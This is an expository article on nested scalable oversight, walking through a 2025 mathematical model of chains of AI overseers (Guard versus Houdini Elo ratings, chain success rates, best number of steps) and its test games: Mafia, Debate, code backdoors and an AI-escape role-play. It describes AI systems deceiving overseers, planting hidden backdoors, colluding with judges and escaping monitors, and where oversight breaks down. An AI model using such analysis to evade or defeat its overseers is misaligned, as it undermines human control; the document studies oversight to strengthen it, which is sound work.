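# Chains of AI overseers: the probability that every step succeeds and the best number of steps

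## What a chain of overseers is and how its success is measured

Nested scalable oversight (NSO) is a proposed way of keeping control over AI systems that are more capable than the people in charge of them. A system that people already trust checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger system passes, people trust it too, and it then checks an even stronger system. In 2025 four researchers published a mathematical model of such chains. It gives the probability that every check succeeds and the number of checks that maximizes this probability.

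The proposal responds to a weakness in how developers train AI. People rate a system's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kind more frequent, which works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that such a contract does what the client wanted. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls tasks that no single person can perform or judge "beyond human scale", and gives economic policy as an example. People could wait some years to see how the economy fares under a policy, but that feedback is far too slow for training.

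Scalable oversight is the general name for methods that let a weaker but trustworthy overseer supervise a stronger system. Under the definition in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the overseer can be a person, a smaller model or a group of imperfect judges. The hope that this can work rests largely on checking often being easier than doing. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes this assumption explicit and gives an example from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, while verifying a finished trip is quick. But judging a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as working it out, though Leike and colleagues think checking is easier again once the system must also explain its answer.

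Checking work is easier than doing it, so an overseer can supervise a system more capable than itself, but presumably only up to some limit. A chain is meant to keep the difference in ability small between each overseer and the system it supervises.

Suppose a company's engineers have tested a system, A, for years and trust it. They also have three newer systems, B, C and D, each a little more capable than the one before, and they want D to write software that no person could review line by line. A would probably miss a flaw that D had carefully hidden, so the engineers have A review B's code for hidden flaws instead. If A finds none, they accept B as an overseer, and B reviews C's code. If B finds none either, they accept C, and C reviews D's code. This chain has four systems and three steps.

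The chain is fragile because B and C are each inspected and then inspect the next system. Suppose B gets a flaw past A. The engineers then trust a system they should have rejected, and they learn very little from B's approval of C. C may still be harmless, but only by luck. No later step corrects the mistake, because A, the only system with a record of its own, does no more inspecting. The 2025 model therefore counts a chain as successful only if every step succeeds.

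### Where the idea came from

Christiano and colleagues proposed an early relative of the chain, iterated amplification, in October 2018. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for several copies of an AI system. Developers then train the system to predict the answers that the person and the copies produce together. The improved system helps the person answer slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small computational puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in the person's place. The system learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers. These results are good evidence for the mechanism, but Christiano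 and colleagues left open whether people can split up messy real problems in the same way.

Recursive reward modelling followed a month later, and it looks more like a chain. A user first trains an agent on tasks simple enough to judge without help. That agent then helps the user judge a second agent on a harder task, and the second helps with a third. The user does a smaller share of the judging each round. Leike and colleagues imagine an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and assessing every draft would take the user too much time, so assistants summarise the plot, check the spelling and keep track of how the characters develop.

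Leike and colleagues also identified the problem that occupies most of the later work, which is whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next or developers can arrange the training so that small mistakes die out. If the errors stay within bounds, they argued, one could show that the whole hierarchy is aligned much as mathematicians prove a statement about all natural numbers by induction, by showing that the first case holds and that each case guarantees the next. But induction requires that guarantee to be certain. If each link holds only 95% of the time, and the links fail independently, ten in a row hold about 60% of the time.

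OpenAI adopted the idea as a research plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which assumed that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company proposed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use a lot of computing power to "iteratively align superintelligence". It promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the project over four years.

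In Google DeepMind's plan of April 2025, Shah and colleagues describe a version called bootstrapping, in which developers use the previous, already aligned generation of AI to judge the new system they are aligning. They write that bootstrapping works well to the extent that the previous generation really is aligned, because only then can developers expect it to do its best as a judge. A misaligned judge might collude with the system under review and not report its bad behaviour. For that case, Shah and colleagues recommend other measures, such as testing the judge on made-up examples of misbehaviour. Several developers' current plans still depend on some chain of this sort.

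### Putting a number on it

These proposals explain why a chain might work but do not estimate how often it would fail. That gap led Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to write *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. In an April 2025 post of the same title, they compare AI with two other dangerous technologies. The United States requires civilian aircraft to have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, and nuclear reactors to keep the frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. Most assurances about oversight chains had been qualitative.

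The comparison mainly shows how strict such limits are. For a three-step chain to fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts, each step can fail only about once in 30,000. Engels and colleagues estimated success rates between roughly 9% and 52% for one particular gap in capability, far below what that limit requires. Regulators also count failures per hour of flight or per year of operation, whereas the model gives a probability per chain, so comparing the two requires knowing how often developers would run a chain.

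The authors hope that, with more realistic tests, the same calculation could estimate the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they describe as apocryphal, Compton and his colleagues calculated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, and Compton supported the test because it was so low.

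*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the reliability of nested oversight among the things worth quantifying, and cites Engels for it. Any such figure is an estimate from experiments and does not prove that oversight will hold. A year later, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still described existing methods of scalable oversight as typically offering empirical rather than formal guarantees.

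### Guards, Houdinis and Elo ratings

Engels and colleagues treat each step as a game between two players. The Guard is the overseer, usually the weaker system. The Houdini, named after the escape artist, is the system being overseen, which they assume tries to defeat the Guard. This assumption is pessimistic, because a real system might not try to escape, and then a poor Guard would do no harm. The model's success rate is best read as the chance that oversight holds when every system in the chain tries to defeat its overseer.

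To turn the players' abilities into probabilities, the study borrows the Elo rating from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives the chance that one player beats the other:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two players' ratings. If they are equal, the exponent is zero and A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. If A is 400 points behind, the exponent is one and A's chance is 1/(1 + 10), or one game in eleven. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds against A by ten, so at 800 points behind, A wins one game in 101.

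*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of programs that play a board game, describes two properties of Elo ratings that matter for oversight. First, the ratings are relative, so adding 500 points to every player's rating changes no prediction. In a small board game, researchers can fix the zero at perfect play, but nobody knows what perfect play would look like for an AI overseer. A Guard rating of 200 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with a Houdini's rating in the same game. Second, Elo ratings assume transitivity, which roughly means that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Rock, paper, scissors is not transitive, and oversight might not be either. An overseer that catches nearly every model's tricks but regularly misses those of one particular model would have a respectable rating, which would overstate how well it oversees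 that model.

The study uses two kinds of Elo rating. A model's general Elo represents its overall capability. Engels and colleagues took these ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ratings ranged from 1103, for a small model from Meta, to 1377, for a version of ChatGPT. Under the Elo formula, that 274-point gap means voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 83% of the time. Votes on chat answers are a rough measure of intelligence, but they allow many models to be compared on one scale.

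Domain Elo is a model's skill in one role of one oversight game. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it fails on one chosen input, and the Guard has to notice. The other games are a party game of hidden identities, a debate before a judge, and a simulated escape from an AI company. Engels and colleagues had the models play one another many times in each game, then fitted ratings to the wins and losses. Each model has two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. These can differ a good deal, since a model may be good at spotting backdoors but poor at writing them.

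The outcome of a step depends only on two domain ratings, the Guard's rating as a Guard and the Houdini's rating as a Houdini. Researchers also use general Elo because the systems that worry people most do not exist yet, so their domain ratings cannot be measured from games. If domain skill rises with general capability in a regular way, researchers can extend the trend to estimate how well a future Houdini would do.

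### Why more steps can help or hurt

A chain with more steps has a smaller gap at each step, which makes each Guard's task easier. But it also has more places to fail, and the whole chain fails if any step does. The best number of steps depends on how these two effects balance.

Suppose the final Houdini is 400 general Elo points above the first Guard, each extra point of general Elo adds one point of domain Elo in either role, and the game favours neither side. A single step then succeeds 9% of the time. Adding an intermediate system halfway up cuts the gap at each step to 200 points, so each Guard wins 24% of the time. But both Guards have to win, so if the two steps are independent, the chain succeeds only about 6% of the time, which is worse than the single step.

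Now suppose that the game favours overseers, so that a Guard would lead an equally capable Houdini by 400 points. This lead cancels the general gap, so a single step succeeds half the time. With two steps, each Guard is 200 points ahead in domain Elo and wins 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. A third step raises each Guard's chance to 82%, but all three Guards must now win, and the chain's success rate falls to 56%. The best number of steps is therefore two, compared with one in the even game.

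## How the model turns a capability gap into a success rate and a best number of steps

The examples so far assumed that each extra point of general Elo adds one point of skill at both overseeing and escaping. This is rarely true in real games. For example, a model can become much better at chat without getting better at spotting backdoors. Engels and colleagues therefore start with a curve that converts general Elo into domain Elo. They then place every system in the chain on the curve, calculate each Guard's chance of winning, and multiply the chances together.

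### From general ability to skill at a game

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* plots a player's skill at a game against their general ability, as a curve with a floor, a slope and a ceiling. Below some level of general ability, a player cannot play the game at all. A toddler struggles to make a legal move in chess, and a slightly brighter toddler does no better. Above that level, skill rises with general ability. Engels and colleagues model the rise as a straight line, though they accept that the real relationship may be curved. At the ceiling, more general ability no longer improves play, so two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, even if one is much cleverer than the other.

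With $g$ for general Elo and $E(g)$ for domain Elo, the curve is

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\min} & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_{\min} + m\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{\max} & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

The slope $m$ is how many points of domain Elo a model gains for each point of general Elo. Every game has two such curves, one for Guards and one for Houdinis, which can differ in slope, floor and ceiling. Engels and colleagues call the shape a double ReLU. A ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function common in neural networks, stays at zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. Subtracting one ReLU from another gives a line that rises and then levels off.

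To see whether the shape occurs at all, they tried it on Counting-to-21, a game unrelated to oversight. Two players take turns counting upwards, saying one to four numbers each turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The player who starts can always win by saying "1" and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each language model wrote a program to play for it, and the programs played one another.

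From the weakest models to the strongest, the ratings were flat, then rose, then flattened again. The weakest models' programs often broke the rules, while the strongest models' programs reliably followed the winning strategy. The maximum rating was higher for the starting player, as expected, because that player can always win the game. A few models lay far from the curve. Engels and colleagues suspect this is because Chatbot Arena voters may reward answers they like as well as answers that show intelligence.

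This is good evidence that language models can produce the three-part shape, but weak evidence that they do so in oversight. Counting-to-21 has a known perfect strategy that today's models can find, but nobody knows the ceiling for detecting a hidden flaw in a large program. In a harder game, all the available models may fall on the sloped part of the curve. Engels and colleagues therefore fit four versions of the curve to each game: a plain line, a line with a floor, a line with a ceiling, and a line with both. They choose between these versions using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises every extra parameter. If the plain line scores best, the data show no sign of a ceiling, but there may still be one just beyond the strongest model.

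### Why the flat parts mostly drop out

The chain calculation uses only the sloping lines. To justify this, Engels and colleagues consider where the starting Guard and the final Houdini, the two ends of the chain, might fall on their curves.

If the starting Guard is already at the Guards' ceiling, a smarter Guard oversees no better. Intermediate systems would then only add chances to fail, so one step is best. One step is also best if the final Houdini is on the Houdinis' floor. Every weaker Houdini is then just as good at escaping, so the first step of a longer chain would be as hard as overseeing the final Houdini directly.

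A starting Guard on the floor has the same rating as a Guard at the foot of the slope, so the calculation can place it there. A final Houdini on the ceiling is no harder to oversee than one at the top of the slope, so the chain can go up to the top of the slope and make its last step directly to the real target.

These arguments cover the ends of the chain but not its middle. Both ends can be on slopes while the Guards reach their ceiling partway up. For example, a code reviewer that already catches every flaw the code reveals gains nothing from being cleverer, but the systems it reviews may still be getting better at hiding flaws. The straight line is then too high for the later Guards. If the best possible Guard leads the final Houdini by only 200 points of domain Elo, the last step succeeds at most 76% of the time, and adding steps can't raise the whole chain's success rate above that.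 Near the start, the line may be too low for the weakest Houdinis, because their floor may be above it, which makes the first steps harder than the formula implies.

### Ratings at each step

Suppose developers want to cross a general gap $D$ in $n$ steps, and they space the systems evenly, so that each step covers $D/n$ points of general Elo. Only differences in rating matter, so the starting Guard's domain Elo can be zero. A Houdini of the same general Elo as the starting Guard then has a rating of $-b$, where $b$ is the Guard's advantage at parity. With $m_G$ for the Guards' slope and $m_H$ for the Houdinis', the two ratings at step $j$ are

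$$G_j = (j-1)\,\frac{m_G D}{n} \qquad\qquad H_j = -b + j\,\frac{m_H D}{n}$$

The Houdini's formula has $j$ where the Guard's has $j-1$ because the Houdini is always one place further up the chain. The system that plays Houdini in one step plays Guard in the next. The April 2025 post *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* compares the chain to a ball bouncing back and forth between the Guard curve and the Houdini curve.

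Engels and colleagues write the ratings with the domain gap, which is the final Houdini's domain Elo minus the starting Guard's. The two versions are equivalent, because $b$ equals $m_H D$ minus the domain gap. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the Guards' chances at the separate steps:

$$P(n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H_j - G_j)/400}}$$

Multiplying in this way is correct only if the steps succeed or fail independently.

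Suppose Guards gain two points of skill for each point of general Elo, Houdinis gain one, and $b$ is 600. If the gap in general Elo is 1200 and the chain has two steps, the one intermediate system is 600 points above the starting Guard in general Elo. Its Houdini rating is $-600 + 600 = 0$, the same as the starting Guard's rating, so the first step succeeds half the time. Its Guard rating is 1200, which is 600 points above the final Houdini's rating of $-600 + 1200 = 600$, so the second step succeeds 97% of the time. The whole chain therefore succeeds 48% of the time, compared with 3% if the starting Guard oversaw the final Houdini directly.

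Nearly all the risk in this chain is in the first step. When the Guards' slope is steeper than the Houdinis', each step is safer than the one before, because the Guard's lead grows by $(m_G - m_H)D/n$ with each step. If the Houdinis' slope is steeper, the riskiest steps are at the end of the chain, where the systems are most capable.

Engels and colleagues find the best number of steps, $n^*$, by calculating $P(n)$ for every $n$ from 1 to 20, continuing until $P(n)$ starts to fall, and picking the $n$ with the largest $P(n)$.

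### A worked example

The formula becomes much simpler when both slopes are 1. Guard and Houdini then improve at the same rate, so the Guard's lead is the same at every step, namely $b - D/n$. The product turns into a power:

$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D/n - b)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

This is the equation that Engels and colleagues analyse, rewritten with $b$, which here is just the general gap minus the domain gap.

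Let $D$ be 1200 and $b$ be 800. A gap of 1200 is more than four times the distance between the weakest and strongest models in the study. With one step, the Guard is 400 points behind in domain Elo and wins 9% of the time. With two steps, each Guard faces a Houdini 600 points above it in general Elo but leads it by 200 in domain Elo. Each Guard wins 76% of the time, so the probability that both steps succeed is $0.76^2$, or 58%. With three steps, each Guard leads by 400 in domain Elo and wins with probability 10/11, so the probability that all three steps succeed is $(10/11)^3$, or 75%.

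| Steps | General gap per step | Guard's lead in domain Elo | Success of each step | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | −400 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 600 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 400 | 400 | 90.9% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 240 | 560 | 96.2% | 82.3% |
| 7 | 171 | 629 | 97.4% | 83.1% |
| 8 | 150 | 650 | 97.7% | 82.9% |
| 10 | 120 | 680 | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| 20 | 60 | 740 | 98.6% | 75.5% |

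Seven steps give the highest success rate, but any number from five to ten comes within about one percentage point of it. Most of the benefit comes from the first few intermediate systems, and a chain of twenty steps does about as well as a chain of three.

Because the peak is so flat, small effects that the formula leaves out can change the best number of steps. If each step also had a 1% chance of failing for a reason unrelated to the capability gap, such as a bug in the testing software, the best number would be five, with a success rate of 78%. Even developers who trusted the formula would do well to choose a number from the lower end of the flat stretch, since every extra step means building and checking another system.

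### When a chain cannot help

The chain in the table works because $b$ is large. In the even game described earlier, with $b$ at zero and a general gap of 400, two steps did worse than one. Odds show why. In a single step the odds against the Guard are 10 to 1, so its chance of winning is $1/(1+10)$. Halving the gap reduces the odds to the square root of 10, about 3.16 to 1, and the chain of two steps succeeds with probability

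$$\frac{1}{(1 + 3.16)^2} = \frac{1}{1 + 6.32 + 10} \approx 0.058$$

The denominator still contains the 10, because the odds at the two steps multiply to the same total. The second step's only effect is to add 6.32 to the denominator. Adding more steps lowers the success rate further. As the gap at each step shrinks, each game approaches a coin toss, and the chance of winning every game falls quickly as the number of games grows. With ten steps the success rate is 0.03%.

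Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best when $b$ is zero. They prove the same in the limit where the Houdini's advantage becomes overwhelming. For the cases in between they rely on numerical runs, in which one step "appears" best. A little algebra on their formula settles those cases too. Write $q$ for the odds against the Guard at each step, so that $P(n) = (1+q)^{-n}$, and split the denominator into two factors:

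$$(1+q)^n = q^n \left(1 + \frac{1}{q}\right)^n, \qquad q^n = 10^{(D - nb)/400}$$

If $b$ is negative, $q^n$ grows with every added step, because each new Guard starts at a disadvantage. The other factor also grows, since $q$ falls as $n$ rises, so the denominator always increases and the success rate always drops. With slopes of 1, then, a chain can beat a single step only if a Guard has an advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability.

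Even a huge edge does not make a chain better than a single step when the general gap is small. When failures are rare, a chain's failure rate is roughly the number of steps times the odds against the Guard at each step. Going from one step to two doubles the number of steps, so halving the gap must cut the odds by more than half. This happens only if $10^{D/800}$ is greater than 2, which requires a general gap of more than 241 points. Below that, two steps have a lower success rate than one, whatever the value of $b$. Longer chains also do worse than one step, because the logarithm of $P(n)$ is a concave function of $n$, so the success rate has a single peak. The models in the study span 274 points of general Elo, so with slopes of 1, the formula gives a chain the advantage only when the gap is almost as wide as that span or wider.

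When the two slopes differ, the boundary between one step being best and several being best is known only from numerical runs. Engels and colleagues find that one step is best when the domain gap exceeds roughly the general gap times the average of the two slopes. In other words, a chain helps if Guards have an advantage over Houdinis of equal general capability, averaged across the whole general gap. Guards can therefore start slightly behind if they improve faster and gain a large enough advantage later.

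### One step for about every 174 points

How long should each step be when a chain does help? Engels and colleagues differentiate $P(n)$ with respect to $n$, treating the number of steps as if it could take any value, and set the result to zero. At the peak,

$$\frac{q}{1+q}\cdot\frac{D \ln 10}{400\,n} = \ln(1+q)$$

The right-hand side is the cost of making the chain longer, and the left-hand side is the gain from narrowing all the gaps. No exact solution for $n$ exists. But $q/(1+q)$ is simply the probability that a single step fails. Calling it $f$ and rearranging gives a more readable version of the same condition:

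$$\frac{D}{n^*} = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{-\ln(1-f)}{f}$$

The left-hand side is now the best general gap per step. $400/\ln 10$ is about 174, and the fraction after it is always greater than 1 and approaches 1 as failures become rare. Before rounding to a whole number of steps, the best gap is therefore always more than about 174 points, and it is larger when Guards are less reliable. If each Guard fails 24% of the time, the best gap is about 200 points.

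Engels and colleagues derive the limit directly. When the Guard's advantage is very large, $q$ is tiny and $\ln(1+q)$ is almost equal to $q$. The two cancel, which leaves

$$n^* \to \frac{D \ln 10}{400} \approx \frac{D}{174}$$

For a general gap of 1500, this gives 8.63 steps, and their numerical search found nine. For the gap of 1200 in the worked example, it gives 6.9, close to the seven in the table. On the Chatbot Arena scale, 174 points is about the difference between Meta's Llama 3 70B, rated 1207, and the ChatGPT version at the top of the study's list, rated 1377.

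The same approximation shows what a chain gains at its best. Each step of 174 points multiplies the odds against the Guard by $e$, about 2.72, compared with a Houdini of equal general ability. Adding up the small failure probabilities gives

$$\text{failure of the best chain} \approx 2.72 \times \frac{D}{174} \times 10^{-b/400}$$

The failure rate of the best chain grows in proportion to the general gap $D$, while the failure rate of a single step, about $10^{(D-b)/400}$, grows exponentially. If $b = 2000$, a Guard loses to an equally capable Houdini about once in 100,000 attempts. In that game, doubling the general gap from 600 to 1200 raises the failure rate of a single step about thirtyfold, from 0.03% to 1%. The failure rate of the best chain doubles, from roughly 0.009% to 0.019%.

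That is the most attractive property of nested oversight, and it depends on a very large advantage that lasts all the way up. For a gap of 1200 points, less favourable games give very different results:

| Guard's advantage at parity ($b$) | Success of one step | Best number of steps | Success of the best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 0.3% | 5 | 1.7% |
| 400 | 1.0% | 6 | 19% |
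| 800 | 9.1% | 7 | 83% |
| 1200 | 50% | 7 | 98% |

Between $b = 200$ and $b = 1200$, the best number of steps hardly changes, but the success rate goes from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. A developer who knew only the general gap could roughly guess how many steps to use but could not tell whether the chain was safe.

### How far rating differences can mislead

Since so much depends on $b$, errors in the fitted ratings matter. One source of error is the Elo formula's requirement that the logarithms of the odds add up. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite against C, then A must be a 4-to-1 favourite against C. This rule can fail in real games, even perfectly transitive ones. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) demonstrate this in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* with a family of games for three players.

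Suppose that in a game of that family, A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the strongest player, since it is the favourite against everyone. But if each pair plays 100 games, B wins 140 in total and A only 110. Ratings fitted to these results put B above A and so wrongly make B the favourite against A.

Bertrand and colleagues study games in which each player has one rating. Engels and colleagues rate Guards and Houdinis separately, but a similar restriction applies. If one Houdini is 200 points harder than another for some Guard, the formula makes it 200 points harder for every Guard. A Guard that is unusually weak against one particular Houdini would violate this. Such errors can affect the chain calculation because the ratings are fitted to all pairs of models, whereas a chain consists of particular pairs. If the Guards' true lead in those pairs were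 100 points smaller than the ratings imply, the seven-step chain in the worked example would succeed 72% of the time instead of 83%. Developers could avoid this error for existing systems by measuring the win rates of the exact pairs they intend to use, but for future systems they have only the ratings.

### Even and uneven spacing

Engels and colleagues space the systems evenly. For slopes of 1, their formula implies that no other spacing does better. Return to the two-step chain with $D = 1200$ and $b = 800$, where the odds against each Guard are 0.316 to 1. Moving the intermediate system up by some distance multiplies the odds at the opening step by a number $t$ and divides the odds at the last step by the same $t$. One divided by the chain's success rate is then

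$$(1 + 0.316\,t)\left(1 + \frac{0.316}{t}\right) = 1.1 + 0.316\left(t + \frac{1}{t}\right)$$

For positive $t$, the sum of $t$ and its reciprocal is smallest when $t$ is 1, meaning the intermediate system is halfway. Moving that system up by 200 points raises $t$ to about 3.16 and cuts the chain's success rate from 58% to 45%.

The same holds for longer chains. If the steps are independent, the negative logarithms of their success rates add up to that of the whole chain. Each step's negative logarithm is a convex function of its gap, so each extra point of gap raises it by more than the last. Shifting points from a wider gap to a narrower one therefore lowers the total, and the chain is most likely to succeed when all the gaps are equal.

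Engels and colleagues keep the even spacing when the slopes differ, and there it is generally not the best choice. Raising the intermediate system by one point takes $m_H$ points off the Guard's lead in the step below it and adds $m_G$ points to the Guard's lead in the step above. At the best position these effects balance, which happens when

$$m_H f_1 = m_G f_2$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the failure probabilities of the lower and upper steps. If Guards improve twice as fast as Houdinis, the lower step should fail twice as often as the upper one.

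The earlier example with slopes of 2 and 1 is far from this balance. Its first step fails half the time and its last step 3% of the time. Moving the intermediate system down from 600 to 450 points above the starting Guard changes the two success rates to 70% and 85%. The chain then succeeds 60% of the time, up from 48%, with no additional system. So for games with unequal slopes, the same formula allows success rates at least as high as the evenly spaced results. But better spacing requires systems with the right general Elo, which developers cannot always get.

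### Why a wider general gap can make oversight easier

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* reports a result it calls counter-intuitive: if the domain gap stays the same, a larger general gap makes oversight easier. With a domain gap of 400 points, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, whatever the general gap. If both slopes are 1, a single step is still the best choice at a general gap of 400. At a general gap of 800, the best number of steps is four, which succeeds 33% of the time. The best number rises to seven steps at 1200, with 83% success, and nine steps at 1600, with 98%.

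This happens because these are four different games. The Guard's advantage at parity, $b$, is the general gap minus the domain gap, so widening the general gap while holding the domain gap fixed raises $b$ by the same amount. In the game with the gap of 1600, a Houdini needs 1600 extra points of general Elo to get 400 points ahead of the starting Guard. Houdinis near the Guard's level must therefore be very weak at escaping, so a chain can pass through those levels in safe steps.

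Within a single game, a more capable target is still harder to oversee. If $b$ stays at 800, the best chain succeeds 88% of the time across a general gap of 800, 83% across 1200 and 78% across 1600. Developers choosing how to oversee a system of a given capability should prefer, among tasks that are equally hard for the starting Guard alone, the one in which equally capable Guards have the largest lead.

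The authors' April 2025 post similarly recommends designing oversight games around tasks that favour Guards from the outset, and in which Guards gain a lot from general ability while Houdinis gain little. A head start raises $b$ at the bottom of the chain, and a steeper slope for Guards increases their lead further up the chain. Developers have some control over both. Leike and colleagues expected checking to become easier when a system has to explain its answer, and requiring explanations would help a chain by making all its Guards better at once.

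## Success rates measured for a single step of oversight

Whether a chain helps depends on how much better Guards perform than Houdinis of equal general ability, and on how that gap changes as both improve. Engels and colleagues measured this in four oversight games, after trying the method on Counting-to-21. In Counting-to-21, a model lost if its program had errors, so the flat stretch at the bottom of the curve partly reflects whether a model could write a working program. The rules of that game determine the winner, but in one of the oversight games another language model decides who wins.

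### Fourteen models with two ratings each

Engels and colleagues list 14 models and ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, so even the strongest model, a version of ChatGPT-4o, is now old. Each model played as Guard against each model as Houdini, which gives up to 196 win rates per game. They left Google's Gemini Pro out of the debates because its hosting service had dropped it, and left Claude 3.5 Haiku out of Wargames because it often refused to play.

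The researchers then reduced the 196 win rates to 28 ratings, two for each model, by choosing the ratings that make the observed results most probable under the Elo formula. They repeated the fit on 200 random resamples of the results to see how much the ratings might vary by chance. Finally, they plotted the ratings against general Elo and picked the shape of the curve with the lowest Akaike score:

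$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters in the curve and $L$ measures how probable the data are under its best fit. A flat stretch adds one parameter, so it lowers the score only if it makes the data more than 2.7 times as probable. Each curve has at most 14 points, and including a gentle levelling-off could easily raise the probability by less than that.

### Mafia

Five villagers (the Guards) play against one Mafia member (the Houdini), whose identity they don't know. Each night the Mafia member removes a villager. Each day the survivors talk for three rounds and vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia member, and the Mafia member wins once only one villager is left.

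Both sides' ratings rose roughly linearly with general Elo, but the Guards' rose faster, so extra capability helped detection more than deception in this game. Engels and colleagues do not state how many games each pair played. They caution that other line-ups, such as several Mafia members or villagers of mixed ability, could change the trends.

Guessing also works fairly well under these rules. If the game opens with a night, as the prompts suggest, the villagers get two votes, the first among five players and the second among three. Removing players at random would then win 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/3), or about 47% of games. A Guard win rate in Mafia well below this therefore means that the Houdini steered the votes, not just that the villagers learned nothing.

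*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), a study of a smaller version of the game, found that larger models did not always do better. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, was the best detector, with 85.7% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, was the worst at 50.6%, about the same as random voting. An upward trend across 14 models can have exceptions this large, which is another reason for developers to test the particular models they intend to use.

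### Debate

In Debate, two models (the Houdinis) argue opposite sides of a question over three rounds, and a judge (the Guard) reads the transcript and picks a side. Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each of four datasets. When a question was about an article, the judge could not read the article.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, stronger judges had higher ratings, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Two other datasets gave similar results. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the ratings of both judges and debaters were mostly flat.

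The debater line is flat because greater capability helps both sides. One debater argues better for the false answer and the other argues better for the true one, so the gains tend to cancel. Debate is also an unusual test of oversight because one of the two Houdinis in effect helps the Guard. Engels and colleagues note that capable debaters might instead collude against the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue whether or not they are true.

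A judge can also do well by already knowing the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges the same question before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The accuracy of one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rose only from 93% before the debate to 96% after it. Engels and colleagues rated judges only on their verdicts after a debate. Part of the rise in their Guard line may therefore come from stronger models already knowing more answers, which would not help an overseer with a question beyond its knowledge.

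### Backdoor Code

The program that the Houdini alters must fail on the chosen input but pass a set of tests that the Houdini can't see. The Houdini has up to five attempts and loses if none works. If one does, the researchers strip the comments from the code, ask the Guard five times whether the program contains a backdoor, and take the majority answer. They drew 225 programs from a collection of competition problems.

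Guards started well ahead. Even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. But as the models improved, the Houdinis' performance rose steeply while the Guards' barely changed, so the Guards' lead shrank. Engels and colleagues call this pattern concerning.

More capable models wrote more working backdoors, but a working backdoor from a strong model was no more likely to get past the Guard than one from a weak model. The steep line therefore reflects programming skill, and there is no sign that more capable models hide backdoors better.

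Suppose a Houdini produces a working backdoor half the time, and the Guard catches 40% of those. The Guard wins 70% of the games, mostly because the Houdini failed on its own. If the Houdini starts producing a working backdoor every time, the Guard's win rate falls to 40%. The Houdini has then gained about 220 Elo points without getting any better at hiding its backdoors. It can gain no more from reliability after that, so its line should flatten unless it also gets better at hiding them.

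The authors point out that their backdoors are simpler than real attacks, which can span several files, and that a person would often find them obvious. They also describe no unaltered programs among those the Guards reviewed. A Guard that flagged every program would have had a perfect record, although it would be useless to a company. Guards were instructed to let legitimate code pass, but the ratings include no penalty for false alarms.

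### Wargames

Wargames is a role-play set at a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI that wants to escape the company's control, and another plays the monitor that tries to contain it. In each of five simulated months, both submit five actions to a Narrator, which writes an account of what happened and tells each player what that player would know. At the end the Narrator decides whether the AI escaped. Each pair of models played 50 games.

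The ratings of the monitors (Guards) rose with general Elo. Engels and colleagues describe the ratings of the escaping side (Houdinis) as mostly constant in the paper, but write in their April 2025 post that these also rose, more slowly and with a messier fit. The Guards' slope is steeper in both accounts, but the Houdinis' slope is evidently uncertain. With fifty games per pair, the measured win rate between two equal players will often land anywhere from 36% to 64%, an error of up to 100 Elo points in either direction. Fitting all the pairs together reduces this noise in the ratings.

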